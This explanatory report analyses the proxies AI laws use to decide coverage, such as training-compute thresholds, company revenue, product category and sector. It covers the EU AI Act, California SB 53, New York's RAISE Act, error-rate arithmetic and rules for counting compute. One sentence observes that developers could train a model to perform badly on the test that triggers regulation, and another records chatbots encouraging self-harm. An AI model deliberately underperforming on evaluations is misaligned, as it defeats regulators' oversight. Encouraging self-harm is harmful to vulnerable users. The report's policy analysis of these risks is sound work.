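# Proxy Triggers in AI Regulation: Compute, Company Size, Product Category and Sector

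## What regulatory triggers are and why laws rely on proxies

A regulatory trigger is the condition in a law that decides whether the law's duties apply to a system or company. Laws on artificial intelligence need triggers because few people want a spell-checker to face the same requirements as a model that might help someone build a weapon. Most of these laws use a proxy, a property that is easier to check than the danger itself, such as the amount of computation used to train a model or the revenue of the company behind it.

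Two cases under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, show how a proxy can go wrong. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Union should regulate ESM3, a model that designs proteins, as a systemic risk. Training ESM3 took about 10^24 arithmetic operations, but the Act presumes such a risk only above 10^25. The Act's original wording also drew some products towards its heavily regulated "high-risk" class merely because their radios needed outside certification, until *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) corrected it.

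If Qureshi and colleagues are right about the dangers, ESM3 is a miss, a dangerous system that the trigger leaves out. The product with the certified radio looks like a false alarm, a harmless system that the trigger covers. Lawyers call a rule with misses under-inclusive and a rule with false alarms over-inclusive.

The unit in the first case is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, one arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. The number in the Act is a total count of these operations, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens to the distance a car has travelled. Chip makers advertise operations per second, which is like the car's speed.

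### Trigger, duty and enforcement

Arguments about AI law often fail to distinguish between whom a rule covers, what it requires, and how violations are detected. The 2026 regulation is a good example for showing the differences because it changed all three at once.

The regulation changed a trigger when it removed the radio products, and it changed a duty when it rewrote the Act's article on staff training, which applies to both providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, while a deployer uses one under its own authority in its business. A firm that plugs another company's model into its own processes is almost always a deployer, according to a compliance guide from Agent Liability EU. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI. Now they must take measures to support that understanding but need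 not guarantee any particular level of it, so the same companies have a lighter duty. The regulation also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on how a system enters the class, so for now a system can match the high-risk description without being subject to those duties.

The regulation expanded the exclusive powers of the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models (those that can do a wide range of tasks, such as the models behind chatbots). With some exceptions, the office now also supervises systems built on these models when the system and the model come from different companies in the same group. National authorities still supervise most other systems.

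The distinction matters because each kind of failure needs a different remedy. When a trigger misses a system, no duty arises, so stricter duties don't help and inspectors have no breach to find. A company that lies about its training computation, however, has broken the law, and the remedy is better inspection. Avoidance, in the sense relevant to trigger design, is lawful. A company changes its product, structure or documents to stay outside the trigger, without a corresponding reduction in danger.

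Some methods of finding problems can also expose a badly chosen trigger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after vetoing an earlier AI bill, recommends outside testing of models, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting incidents after release. Unlike a trigger, incident reporting doesn't require a regulator to specify beforehand which harms to look for. It could therefore reveal dangerous systems that the law had left out, provided that people may report on those systems too. Whistleblowing is less useful for this purpose. The report notes that an employee may see a company release a model against its own safety policy and still have no violation of law to report. Employees of a company outside the trigger would have even fewer violations to report, because fewer laws apply to it.

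Deciding what a law covers is hard enough that the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address only that question. Five kinds of trigger recur in AI law, and a single statute may combine several. For example, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, California's SB 53 first selects models by training computation and then reserves its strictest rules for developers with large revenues.

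| Property that the law checks | Example |
|---|---|
| Computation used in training | EU AI Act, Article 51(2) |
| Size of the company | California SB 53 |
| Category of product | EU AI Act, Article 6(1) |
| Sector or use | EU AI Act, Annex III |
| Human role in a decision | California's rules on automated decision-making technology |

### Why not simply regulate "dangerous systems"?

If a law simply covered "dangerous" AI systems, the official or court that got the first case would have to decide which systems those are, and specialists disagree about that. On AI tools for biology, Qureshi and colleagues cite one group of researchers who think today's tools are unlikely to add to real-world risk, and others who think it highly likely that AI will make it significantly easier for bad actors to develop biological weapons. Qureshi and colleagues' own ratings of ESM3 are, as they state, subjective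 judgements based on the model's documentation rather than on measurements.

Evidence of danger also tends to come late. A developer can test a finished model only after paying to train it, so testing does little to help a company predict, before it spends the money, whether the law will apply. Some abilities appear even later, when someone fine-tunes the model or finds a better way to prompt it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that it is far harder to show that a model lacks an ability than to show that it has one.

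Thorough testing also takes time and money, which small developers and academics may not have, and testing whether a model can help with biological weapons takes rare expertise and sensitive information as well. The results are also less reliable than a legal threshold requires. The same article points out that evaluators have no standard method, that scores shift with small changes in the wording of a prompt, and that test questions sometimes leak into training data. Two competent evaluators could reasonably disagree about whether the same model crosses the threshold. Outsiders need deep access to the model to check the result, and developers have been reluctant to give it. A developer who knows which test triggers regulation also has a reason to train the model to do badly on it.

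The number of operations used in training is easier to measure than a model's danger. Developers budget their computation before training begins, so they can work out in advance whether they will cross a threshold. Afterwards, an auditor can check the figure against chip-hours, which cloud companies already record to bill their customers. The industry has no common standard for what to include in the count, but that is a much smaller disagreement than one about danger. Revenue and product certification are even easier to check, since companies produce the accounts and certificates for other reasons.

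A trigger must be more than easy to check. In *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, the Institute for Law & AI's response to the California group, Arnold, Bullock and colleagues ask how well a definition tracks risk and resists circumvention, and whether it is clear and flexible. These qualities conflict with one another. Revenue, for example, is about as clear as a legal criterion gets, but it indicates little about what a model can do.

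Lawmakers sometimes regulate a harm without using a proxy. The 2026 regulation bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, regardless of computation or company size. A provider may not sell a system meant for that purpose, or one that lacks adequate safeguards and for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". This can work, presumably, because hardly anyone disputes the harm and a tester can see it in the output. It is much harder to determine whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and waiting for someone to try would be dangerous.

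### Rules, standards and errors in both directions

Legal theorists have studied this choice for decades as one between rules and standards. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, uses the example of a police officer. An officer enforcing a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, measures speeds and hands out tickets but has no power to decide which speeds are unsafe. An officer told to "ensure safe driving", which is a standard, has to make that decision.

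*Playing by the Rules* (Schauer, 1991) gives the fuller theory, which treats rules as entrenched generalisations. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, rests on the justification that only responsible people should drive. The law uses age because it generally goes with responsibility, though some fifteen-year-olds are careful and some adults are reckless. The age limit is a rule to the extent that officials follow it even when doing so conflicts with its justification. If they set it aside whenever it gave the wrong answer, it would be only a rule of thumb.

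Any trigger built on a generalisation will therefore produce both misses and false alarms. DeCew, in a review of Schauer's book, notes that such errors do not make a rule defective, though a bad case does raise the question of whether to keep the rule or revise it. In AI law, one harmless model above a threshold, or one dangerous model below it, does not show that the threshold was badly drafted. A useful criticism would show that the errors are too many or too serious, or that another workable trigger would produce fewer.

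Schauer adds that even a rule that fits its purpose perfectly can fail in a situation its writers did not imagine. Such situations arise quickly in AI. Training computation looked like a better guide to a model's ability before developers began using so much computation to answer each query, as Maldonado notes of the newer reasoning models. LawAI accepts that a law must set some threshold and that any threshold will go out of date.

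Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when they get their content. Lawmakers define a rule before people act, whereas a court or agency defines a standard afterwards, when applying it to what somebody did. Conduct is more likely to reflect a rule announced beforehand, which is much of a rule's appeal to a regulator who wants developers to take precautions before training a model. Kaplow treats a law's complexity as a separate question. This is useful for AI because many of the errors a single compute threshold produces come from its simplicity, and a legislature could reduce them with a more complex rule, without adopting a standard. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, took this approach by setting a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Applying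 the lower threshold requires someone to verify how much of the training data was biological.

Legislators often know what their triggers leave out. The text of SB 53, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), includes a finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that California may then need another law.

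### First filter or final test

How much a proxy's errors matter depends on what happens to a system that crosses the threshold. The proxy can serve as a first filter, which selects systems for a closer look, or as a final test, which determines whether a law's duties apply. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) supports using compute only as a first filter. It argues that crossing the threshold should lead to notification, evaluation and risk assessment, and that the results should inform the choice of safeguards.

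A harmless system caught by a filter goes through roughly one assessment, while one caught by a final test must meet the whole set of duties for as long as the law lasts. Lawmakers can therefore set a filter low and catch many harmless systems, which would be hard to justify if catching a system were enough to impose the duties.

The AI Act's compute threshold is closer to a filter. Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", but its developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The threshold does slightly more than filter, since providers of models in the class must also secure them against attack and reduce the risks they find, but much of what the Act requires is testing and reporting. SB 53's revenue line is a final test. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency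 in Frontier AI Act* page defines a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, so a developer with lower revenue falls outside the category regardless of what its models can do.

Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts some systems from the high-risk class if they pose no significant risk of harm, and the provider makes that assessment. The provider must document it and register the system, and the authorities can ask to see the reasoning. This is a weaker check than an outside evaluation because the provider benefits from finding no significant risk.

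Closer review can release harmless systems that the proxy caught by mistake, but it can't catch dangerous systems below the threshold, because nobody examines them. Schauer noticed a similar imbalance in how people see official power. Letting a well-behaved guide dog into a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign seems a modest use of discretion, while extending the sign to bears and pigs seems bolder and raises the question of whether the official had the authority to do it. Correcting misses therefore usually requires an explicit power in the statute. Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold. But designation has its own trigger, because the model must already count as general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues see this requirement as the main obstacle to designating ESM3.

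## How to count a trigger's misses and false alarms

The usual way to count a trigger's errors comes from diagnostic testing. It sorts systems by whether they are dangerous and whether the law covers them. Suppose developers have released 200 AI models, 10 of them dangerous, and a trigger covers 8 of the dangerous models and 32 of the others.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 8 | 32 (false alarms) | 40 |
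| Not covered | 2 (misses) | 158 | 160 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The miss rate is the share of dangerous models that the trigger does not cover, 2 in 10, or 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless models that it covers, 32 in 190, or about 17%. Precision is the share of covered models that are dangerous, 8 in 40, or 20%.

These rates have different denominators, so a supporter can accurately say that the law catches 80% of dangerous models, while an opponent can accurately say that 80% of the models it burdens are harmless. The share of all models that the trigger sorts correctly is a poor way to settle the argument, because a law that covered no models would score 95%, compared with 83% for the trigger here.

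### Why most covered systems are harmless when danger is rare

Precision depends on how common danger is, as well as on the quality of the proxy. Suppose the market grows to 2,000 models, still with 10 dangerous ones, and the miss rate and false-alarm rate stay the same. The trigger still catches 8 dangerous models, but it now covers about 335 harmless ones too, and precision falls to about 2%. In general, if b is the share of models that are dangerous (the base rate), m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

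precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

When b is very small, the false alarms in the second term of the denominator far outnumber the correct detections. To reach a precision of even 50% in the larger market, the trigger would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.4%.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) works through the same problem for lie detectors. If 20 of 10,000 employees were serious security violators, a test that caught 16 of them would also flag about 1,600 innocent employees. Its error rates are almost the same as those of the invented trigger, yet only about 1% of the people it flagged would be guilty. The polygraph itself is less accurate than this test. With a weaker test that the report also considers, about 81% of the people flagged would be guilty if half of those tested were, but only about 0.4% if one in a thousand were. Across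 the cases the report calculates, the base rate affected this share far more than the accuracy of the test or the threshold for failing it.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, lawmakers need a better proxy or a second criterion. Otherwise they have to choose which error to reduce, and *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) argues that they can't make that choice on scientific grounds alone. Research can show how an AI system comes to discriminate, for example, but not how much risk of discrimination people should accept.

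### When coverage is worth its cost

Whether low precision is acceptable depends on the cost of compliance and the size of the danger.

Let p be the chance that a system causes some harm if nobody oversees it, and H the size of that harm in money. The expected harm is p × H. If oversight prevents a share e of it, the expected saving is p × H × e. With a compliance cost of c, covering the system is worthwhile when

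p × H × e > c

Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, use the same product to judge American spending against terrorism. Suppose compliance for an AI model costs $2 million, the harm would be $1 billion, and oversight prevents a tenth of it. If p is the probability of the harm, the expected saving is $100 million multiplied by p, so the law should cover models for which p exceeds 2%.

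The chance p differs from precision because a dangerous model may never hurt anyone. Suppose that each dangerous model in the table has a 10% chance of causing the billion-dollar harm, and the harmless models have none. Across the 40 covered models, the average p is 20% of 10%, or 2%, and the law breaks even because it costs $80 million in compliance and prevents $80 million in expected harm. In the market of 2,000 models, the benefit is the same but compliance costs nearly $690 million. The benefit would exceed the cost only if compliance cost less than about $233,000 per model.

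The same arithmetic supports using a loose proxy as a first filter. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that requiring developers to register large models has little downside, whereas rules that stop them deploying certain models need careful cost-benefit analysis. That analysis should count the value of useful products the rules delay, as well as the paperwork.

A threshold can be badly placed even if covering the models above it is worthwhile on average. A few very dangerous models may justify the cost of covering the whole group, even though covering the models just above the threshold costs more than it saves. Lawmakers should therefore ask whether the next model that a slightly lower threshold would bring in is worth covering.

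Finding numbers to put into the rule is harder. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to do this for cyberattacks. To estimate the harm AI adds, they multiply the number of attempted attacks a year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the same product for a world without AI. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, but the plausible range is $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they assumed many of the other inputs. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set any number.

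When nobody knows p, an analyst can calculate how large it would have to be for a measure to be worth its cost. Mueller and Stewart did this for the roughly $75 billion a year that the United States had added to its homeland security spending after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They assumed that the money cut the risk by 45%, which they considered generous. Even then, it would pay for itself only if, without it, the country would face 1,667 successful attacks a year costing $100 million each, or one costing $5 trillion every 30 years. They concluded that the spending was excessive and that officials had justified it by picturing the worst case and neglecting its probability.

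Their criticism also applies to AI, but the arithmetic shows why it doesn't persuade people who worry about catastrophe. If H is $1 trillion instead of $1 billion, the required p falls from 2% to 0.002%. Nobody can tell whether a particular model's chance of causing such a disaster is 0.001% or 0.01%, and the decision to cover the model depends on which is right.

### One line for several harms

A model can pose several dangers, and each has its own break-even point. With the same $2 million cost and the same effectiveness, a possible harm of $10 billion justifies covering any model for which p exceeds 0.2%. A harm of $10 million never justifies it, because oversight would save only $1 million even if the harm were certain. A single threshold can therefore be too lax for the larger danger and too strict for the smaller one. Lawmakers can add the savings together if the same duty guards against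 both dangers, but a duty to test whether a model can help with bioweapons, for example, does little about defamation.

Drug regulators also have to weigh misses against false alarms. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) examines the convention that a clinical trial should have no more than a 2.5% chance of endorsing a drug that doesn't work. It weighs the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one, and puts the best limit at 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, a terminal illness for which it assumes no existing therapy, and at 1.2% for prostate cancer, which is less deadly.

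In AI, the proxy may also track one danger much better than another. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compares the computation needed for harmful campaigns that use small models with the computation used in ordinary research and business. A single biomedical experiment uses enough computation to generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content. A limit low enough to stop mass-produced fakes would therefore disrupt a lot of legitimate work, and a limit set for dangers that only the largest models pose would not stop the fakes.

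### Nobody has a list of dangerous systems

Outside the invented example, nobody knows which models are dangerous, and the law doesn't define how much risk makes a system dangerous. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, found no major AI framework that sets an acceptable level of risk in numbers. By contrast, aviation standards allow a critical function such as flight control to fail at most once in a billion operating hours. Levy and Perl want public authorities to set a comparable figure for AI systems and check statistically whether they meet it, though their method measures only a system's own errors, not what malicious users might do with it.

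Danger also depends on who can access a system. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) rates biological tools by their capabilities, their accessibility and the possible consequences of misuse. A model first counted as harmless could therefore count as dangerous once its developer publishes it for anyone to download, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

Anyone counting errors has to use a substitute for the true list of dangerous models, and mistakes in the substitute distort the count. A dangerous model wrongly labeled harmless is counted as a false alarm if the law covers it, and left out of the misses if the law doesn't.

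Capability tests are the most direct substitute, but a test that finds no harmful outputs is weak evidence when the harm is rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much an evaluator learns when a model answers 520 test prompts without a harmful output. That result shifts the odds in favour of a 0.5% harm rate over a 1% rate by a factor of nearly 14, but in favour of a 0.05% rate over a 0.1% rate by a factor of only 1.3. For harm rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 harmless answers would shift the odds in favour of half that rate by less than a factor of two.

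Making a test better at telling dangerous models from safe ones helps more than making it longer. In one of Kaur's illustrations, testers who try to break a model succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed attempt by these testers is as informative as about 4,400 prompts from an ordinary test at a harm rate of 0.1%.

Tests can also miss danger when testers don't try hard enough. Anterola and colleagues discuss an exercise in which AI agents attack a simulated corporate network in 32 steps. Raising the amount of text an agent could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of words) improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. An agent that fails may therefore have had too few tokens. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that leading models came close to its danger line for troubleshooting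 biology experiments, even though the testers made little effort to draw out their abilities. It says more effort would probably have taken the models over the line.

Some developers declare danger levels for their own models, which saves outsiders from testing them, but the companies define those levels differently. In April 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as "High" for cyber risk and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, against 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. A researcher who relied on declarations would have counted GPT-5.5 as dangerous but not Mythos Preview. Declarations can also overstate danger. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" for biological and chemical risk as a precaution, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence.

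Vague definitions make such declarations hard to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 10% on quantitative thresholds because its framework listed biological tests without saying which results would lead to safeguards. Declarations also reveal few misses, because the companies that publish them tend to be the large developers that laws already cover.

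Incident records describe harm that has occurred, but they can't include a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count depends on the amount of use and people's readiness to report, as well as the harm per use. They searched one database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 2 matching entries for 2024, describing 2 cases, and 12 for 2025, describing between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Three of the 2025 entries were composite accounts, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users.

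The databases rely heavily on news coverage. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of incidents involving children, warns that harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event to report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that the records over-represent large, English-speaking companies. This would make a trigger based on company size look more accurate than it is, because dangerous systems from small companies would be less likely to appear among the misses. Mandatory reporting could fill some of these gaps, but Mengesha and colleagues describe the existing duties in the European Union and California as narrow. The duties also apply mainly to systems and developers that the laws already cover, so the resulting records would leave out many of the same cases that the triggers miss.

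Experts can classify systems that no law covers. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an earlier review of 57 leading tools that marked 13 "Red" (high concern) and 15 "Amber" (case-by-case follow-up). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites what appear to be the same results and adds that 61.5% of the high-risk tools were fully open source. In *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, Smith, Rose and colleagues favour assessments based on published literature and consultation over direct tests for such specialised tools.

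The labels are still judgements, and experts disagree about biological risk. A sample of leading tools also can't show what share of all tools are dangerous, and precision depends on that share. If lawmakers build a trigger from the criteria the experts used, it will look accurate even if those criteria are wrong.

A random sample of uncovered systems would avoid the bias towards leading tools, but it could easily miss rare dangers. If experts examined 40 of the 160 uncovered models in the invented example, they would have a 56% chance of picking neither of the two dangerous ones.

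## How training-compute thresholds work

Lawmakers chose training compute as a trigger partly because developers can calculate it before training begins, and partly because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable.

### The link between computation and capability

The evidence for this link comes from research on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers use more resources to train them. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next token. When a developer divides compute well between a bigger model and more data, the loss falls roughly in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the training compute. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

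Scaling laws predict average loss, and only for models built by similar methods. They don't predict the loss at which a model becomes able to help with a cyberattack. Regulators have decent reason to expect more from a model trained with 10^26 operations than from a similar one trained with 10^24, but scaling laws don't justify drawing the line at 10^25 instead of 3 × 10^25. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn point out in *Beyond FLOPs* that European and American regulators chose different thresholds without explaining either choice.

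The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) adds a practical reason for using training compute. It combines model size and the amount of training data in one number, so a law needs only one threshold. One of the Commission's unnamed example models has 3.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and took 7.5 × 10^22 operations to train. Another has only 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10^23 operations, because its developer used eleven times as much text. Measuring size alone would have placed the first model above the second.

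### Estimating the total

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model performs two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much work, or four more operations per parameter.

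Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the threshold in the EU AI Act, but well under half of the 10^26 that American states use. Meta chose both inputs before it began training, so it could have calculated this figure in advance.

A developer can also calculate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieve. The Commission's example for Nvidia's H100 chip assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 operations in about 23 days and 10^26 in about 234 days.

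In the 6 × P × D formula, P should include only the parameters used for each token. This matters for "mixture-of-experts" models, which process each token with only some of their parameters. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for each token, and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its training takes about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. An outsider who knew only the total parameter count would calculate 5.4 × 10^25 and wrongly conclude that the model exceeded the European threshold.

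### The laws and their current status

| Law | Threshold (operations) | Consequence of crossing it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for mainly biological data | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US Treasury investment rule | 10^23; 10^25, or 10^24 for mainly biological data | Notice above the lowest figure, prohibition above the others, for certain investments in Chinese AI | In effect since January 2025 |
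| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | Presumption of high-impact capabilities; notification | Applies since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| Commission guidelines | 10^23, plus certain types of output | Sign that a model is general-purpose | Published July 2025; not binding |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26, plus other conditions | Risk management | In force since January 2026 |
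| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar to California | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Similar to California, with audits for large developers | Takes effect in January 2027; many duties start in 2028 |

The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. No model on the market had reached it at the time, according to Maldonado, and the order's drafters meant it to be temporary. The order also covered large computing clusters, with a threshold of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size running at its full theoretical speed would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days. President Trump's Executive Order 14148 revoked the order, but the figure remains in state law.

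The European Union uses two figures. The Act doesn't say how much computation makes a model general-purpose, so the European Commission supplied a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must then supply documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. But a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations, and an unusually versatile model can qualify with less than 10^23. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records that the consultation draft proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that several of its reference models, which academics and non-profits had trained purely for research, were not typical of what the Act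 should cover.

Under the Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate training compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate is too low to require notification, they must keep tracking the total. In a notification, the provider gives the compute figure to two significant digits and explains how it was calculated, and can attach arguments that the model poses no systemic risk.

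The 2026 revision of the Act kept the 10^25 figure and the European Commission's power to change it as technology develops. Both appear in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the Commission's *Article 51* page. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one.

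California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to train with that much computation. Unlike the Commission, California's Department of Technology can't change the number. By January 2027, and every year after that, it must recommend whether the legislature should change it. The department must consider how early a developer can tell that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

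New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, originally required both 10^26 operations and a computing cost above $100 million, and it covered models distilled from those that met this test. Amendments in March 2026 removed the cost test and the distillation clause. The definition of a frontier model in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is now the same as California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

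Illinois became the third state to adopt this template (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026) when Governor Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on the same date as New York's, but many of its duties begin in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the training-compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 floating-point operations. A system must also meet the decree's conditions on how advanced it is and how seriously it could affect people's lives and rights. Developers of systems that meet all these criteria must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

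### Which operations count

Applying a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations requires a rule for which computation counts toward the total, because developers rarely train a model in one run. They experiment, generate synthetic training data, train the main model, adjust it with further rounds of training, and sometimes keep improving it after release.

Under the three state laws, the training-compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. None of the laws specifies whether it also includes the computation used to generate training data.

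The European Commission gives more detail and counts computation differently for its two figures. The 10^23 criterion covers only operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters, while for the 10^25 threshold a provider should generally include all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. If the provider generates 100 private samples of training text and keeps the best 10, the computation behind all 100 counts toward the 10^25 threshold. Computation used to generate publicly available synthetic data does not count, because that data may be impossible to tell apart from other public text.

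Later training by the same provider also counts toward the total, because the Commission treats a model as the same model throughout its lifecycle. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations before release would cross the threshold if its provider later used another 2 × 10^24 to improve it.

Reinforcement learning makes the simple formula less reliable. The model makes many attempts at a task, and training reinforces the ones that worked. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. If a developer trains the model on one attempt in ten, it spends about 20 operations per parameter on generation for every token it keeps, and 6 on training with that token. Applying 6 × P × D to the kept tokens alone would miss more than three-quarters of the operations. The failed attempts should presumably count under the Commission's rule on discarded samples, although the Commission excludes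 the training of the separate "reward models" that score the attempts.

The exclusion for distillation probably has the largest effect. Suppose a developer has trained a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B and uses it to generate a trillion tokens of private training text for a smaller model. Generating the text takes about 8 × 10^23 operations, which count toward the threshold. Training the smaller model, with 30 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, takes another 1.8 × 10^24. The official total is 2.6 × 10^24, about a quarter of the threshold. If the larger model's training also counted, the total would be about 4.1 × 10^25.

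The main principle Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* is that a developer should count all the computation it spends on a project, however indirectly it contributes to the finished model. Their example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. According to Casper and colleagues, that figure left out the cost of training R1, a stronger model whose outputs DeepSeek used to improve V3.

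| Computation | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training the larger model in distillation | Excluded | Counted, unless it is a free, open model from someone else |
| Abandoned experiments and training branches | Excluded if people only learn lessons from them | Counted if they belong to the project |
| Existing model weights built into the new model | Counted | Excluded if free and open, with a possible exception for the developer's own recent releases |
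| Tests of the finished model | Excluded | Excluded only if their sole purpose is to reduce risks to society |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Excluded | Counted |

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, published narrower guidance in 2024. It would count only end-to-end training, leave out repeated calculations and discarded branches, and let the method vary with the context. Casper and colleagues object that developers could then move much of a project's computation into exempt activities, though they agree with the Forum that reasonable approximations are acceptable. The Commission is closer to the Forum on repeated calculations and failed experiments, but it also counts the computation used to generate private synthetic data, which happens outside the training run.

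Some of these disagreements affect the total much more than others. During training, developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again when needed. If a developer recalculated all of them, counting the repeated work would raise the total from six operations per parameter per token to about eight, and a run like Llama's from 3.8 × 10^25 operations to about 5.1 × 10^25. Counting the larger model used in distillation can raise the total more than tenfold, as in the example above.

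A broad count closes loopholes but is harder to audit. A company's research feeds into many models, and Casper and colleagues accept that it isn't always possible to assign an experiment to one project. They would exempt safety work so that developers don't skimp on it, but this also gives companies a reason to label ordinary improvements as safety work. To address both problems, they propose that developers justify each estimate and exemption in an itemised report, much as companies document their financial accounts. They also want regulators to update the thresholds and accounting rules regularly.

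Their remaining principle is that a law should set separate thresholds for computation and cost, and cover any model that exceeds either one. Developers can substitute one for the other, since machine-generated data takes a lot of computation but little money, while human-written data costs a lot but takes little computation. New York's original law also used both measures but required a model to exceed both, so its cost test could only reduce the number of models covered.

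### Checking the developer's figure

All these totals come from the developers themselves. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that neither the European Union, the United States nor the United Kingdom had an independent technical means of checking them. Cloud companies' billing records could help now, but each company's records cover only its own customers, and none cover what a developer runs in its own data centres. Software can recognise AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Chips that securely count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and then about four more years to spread widely enough.

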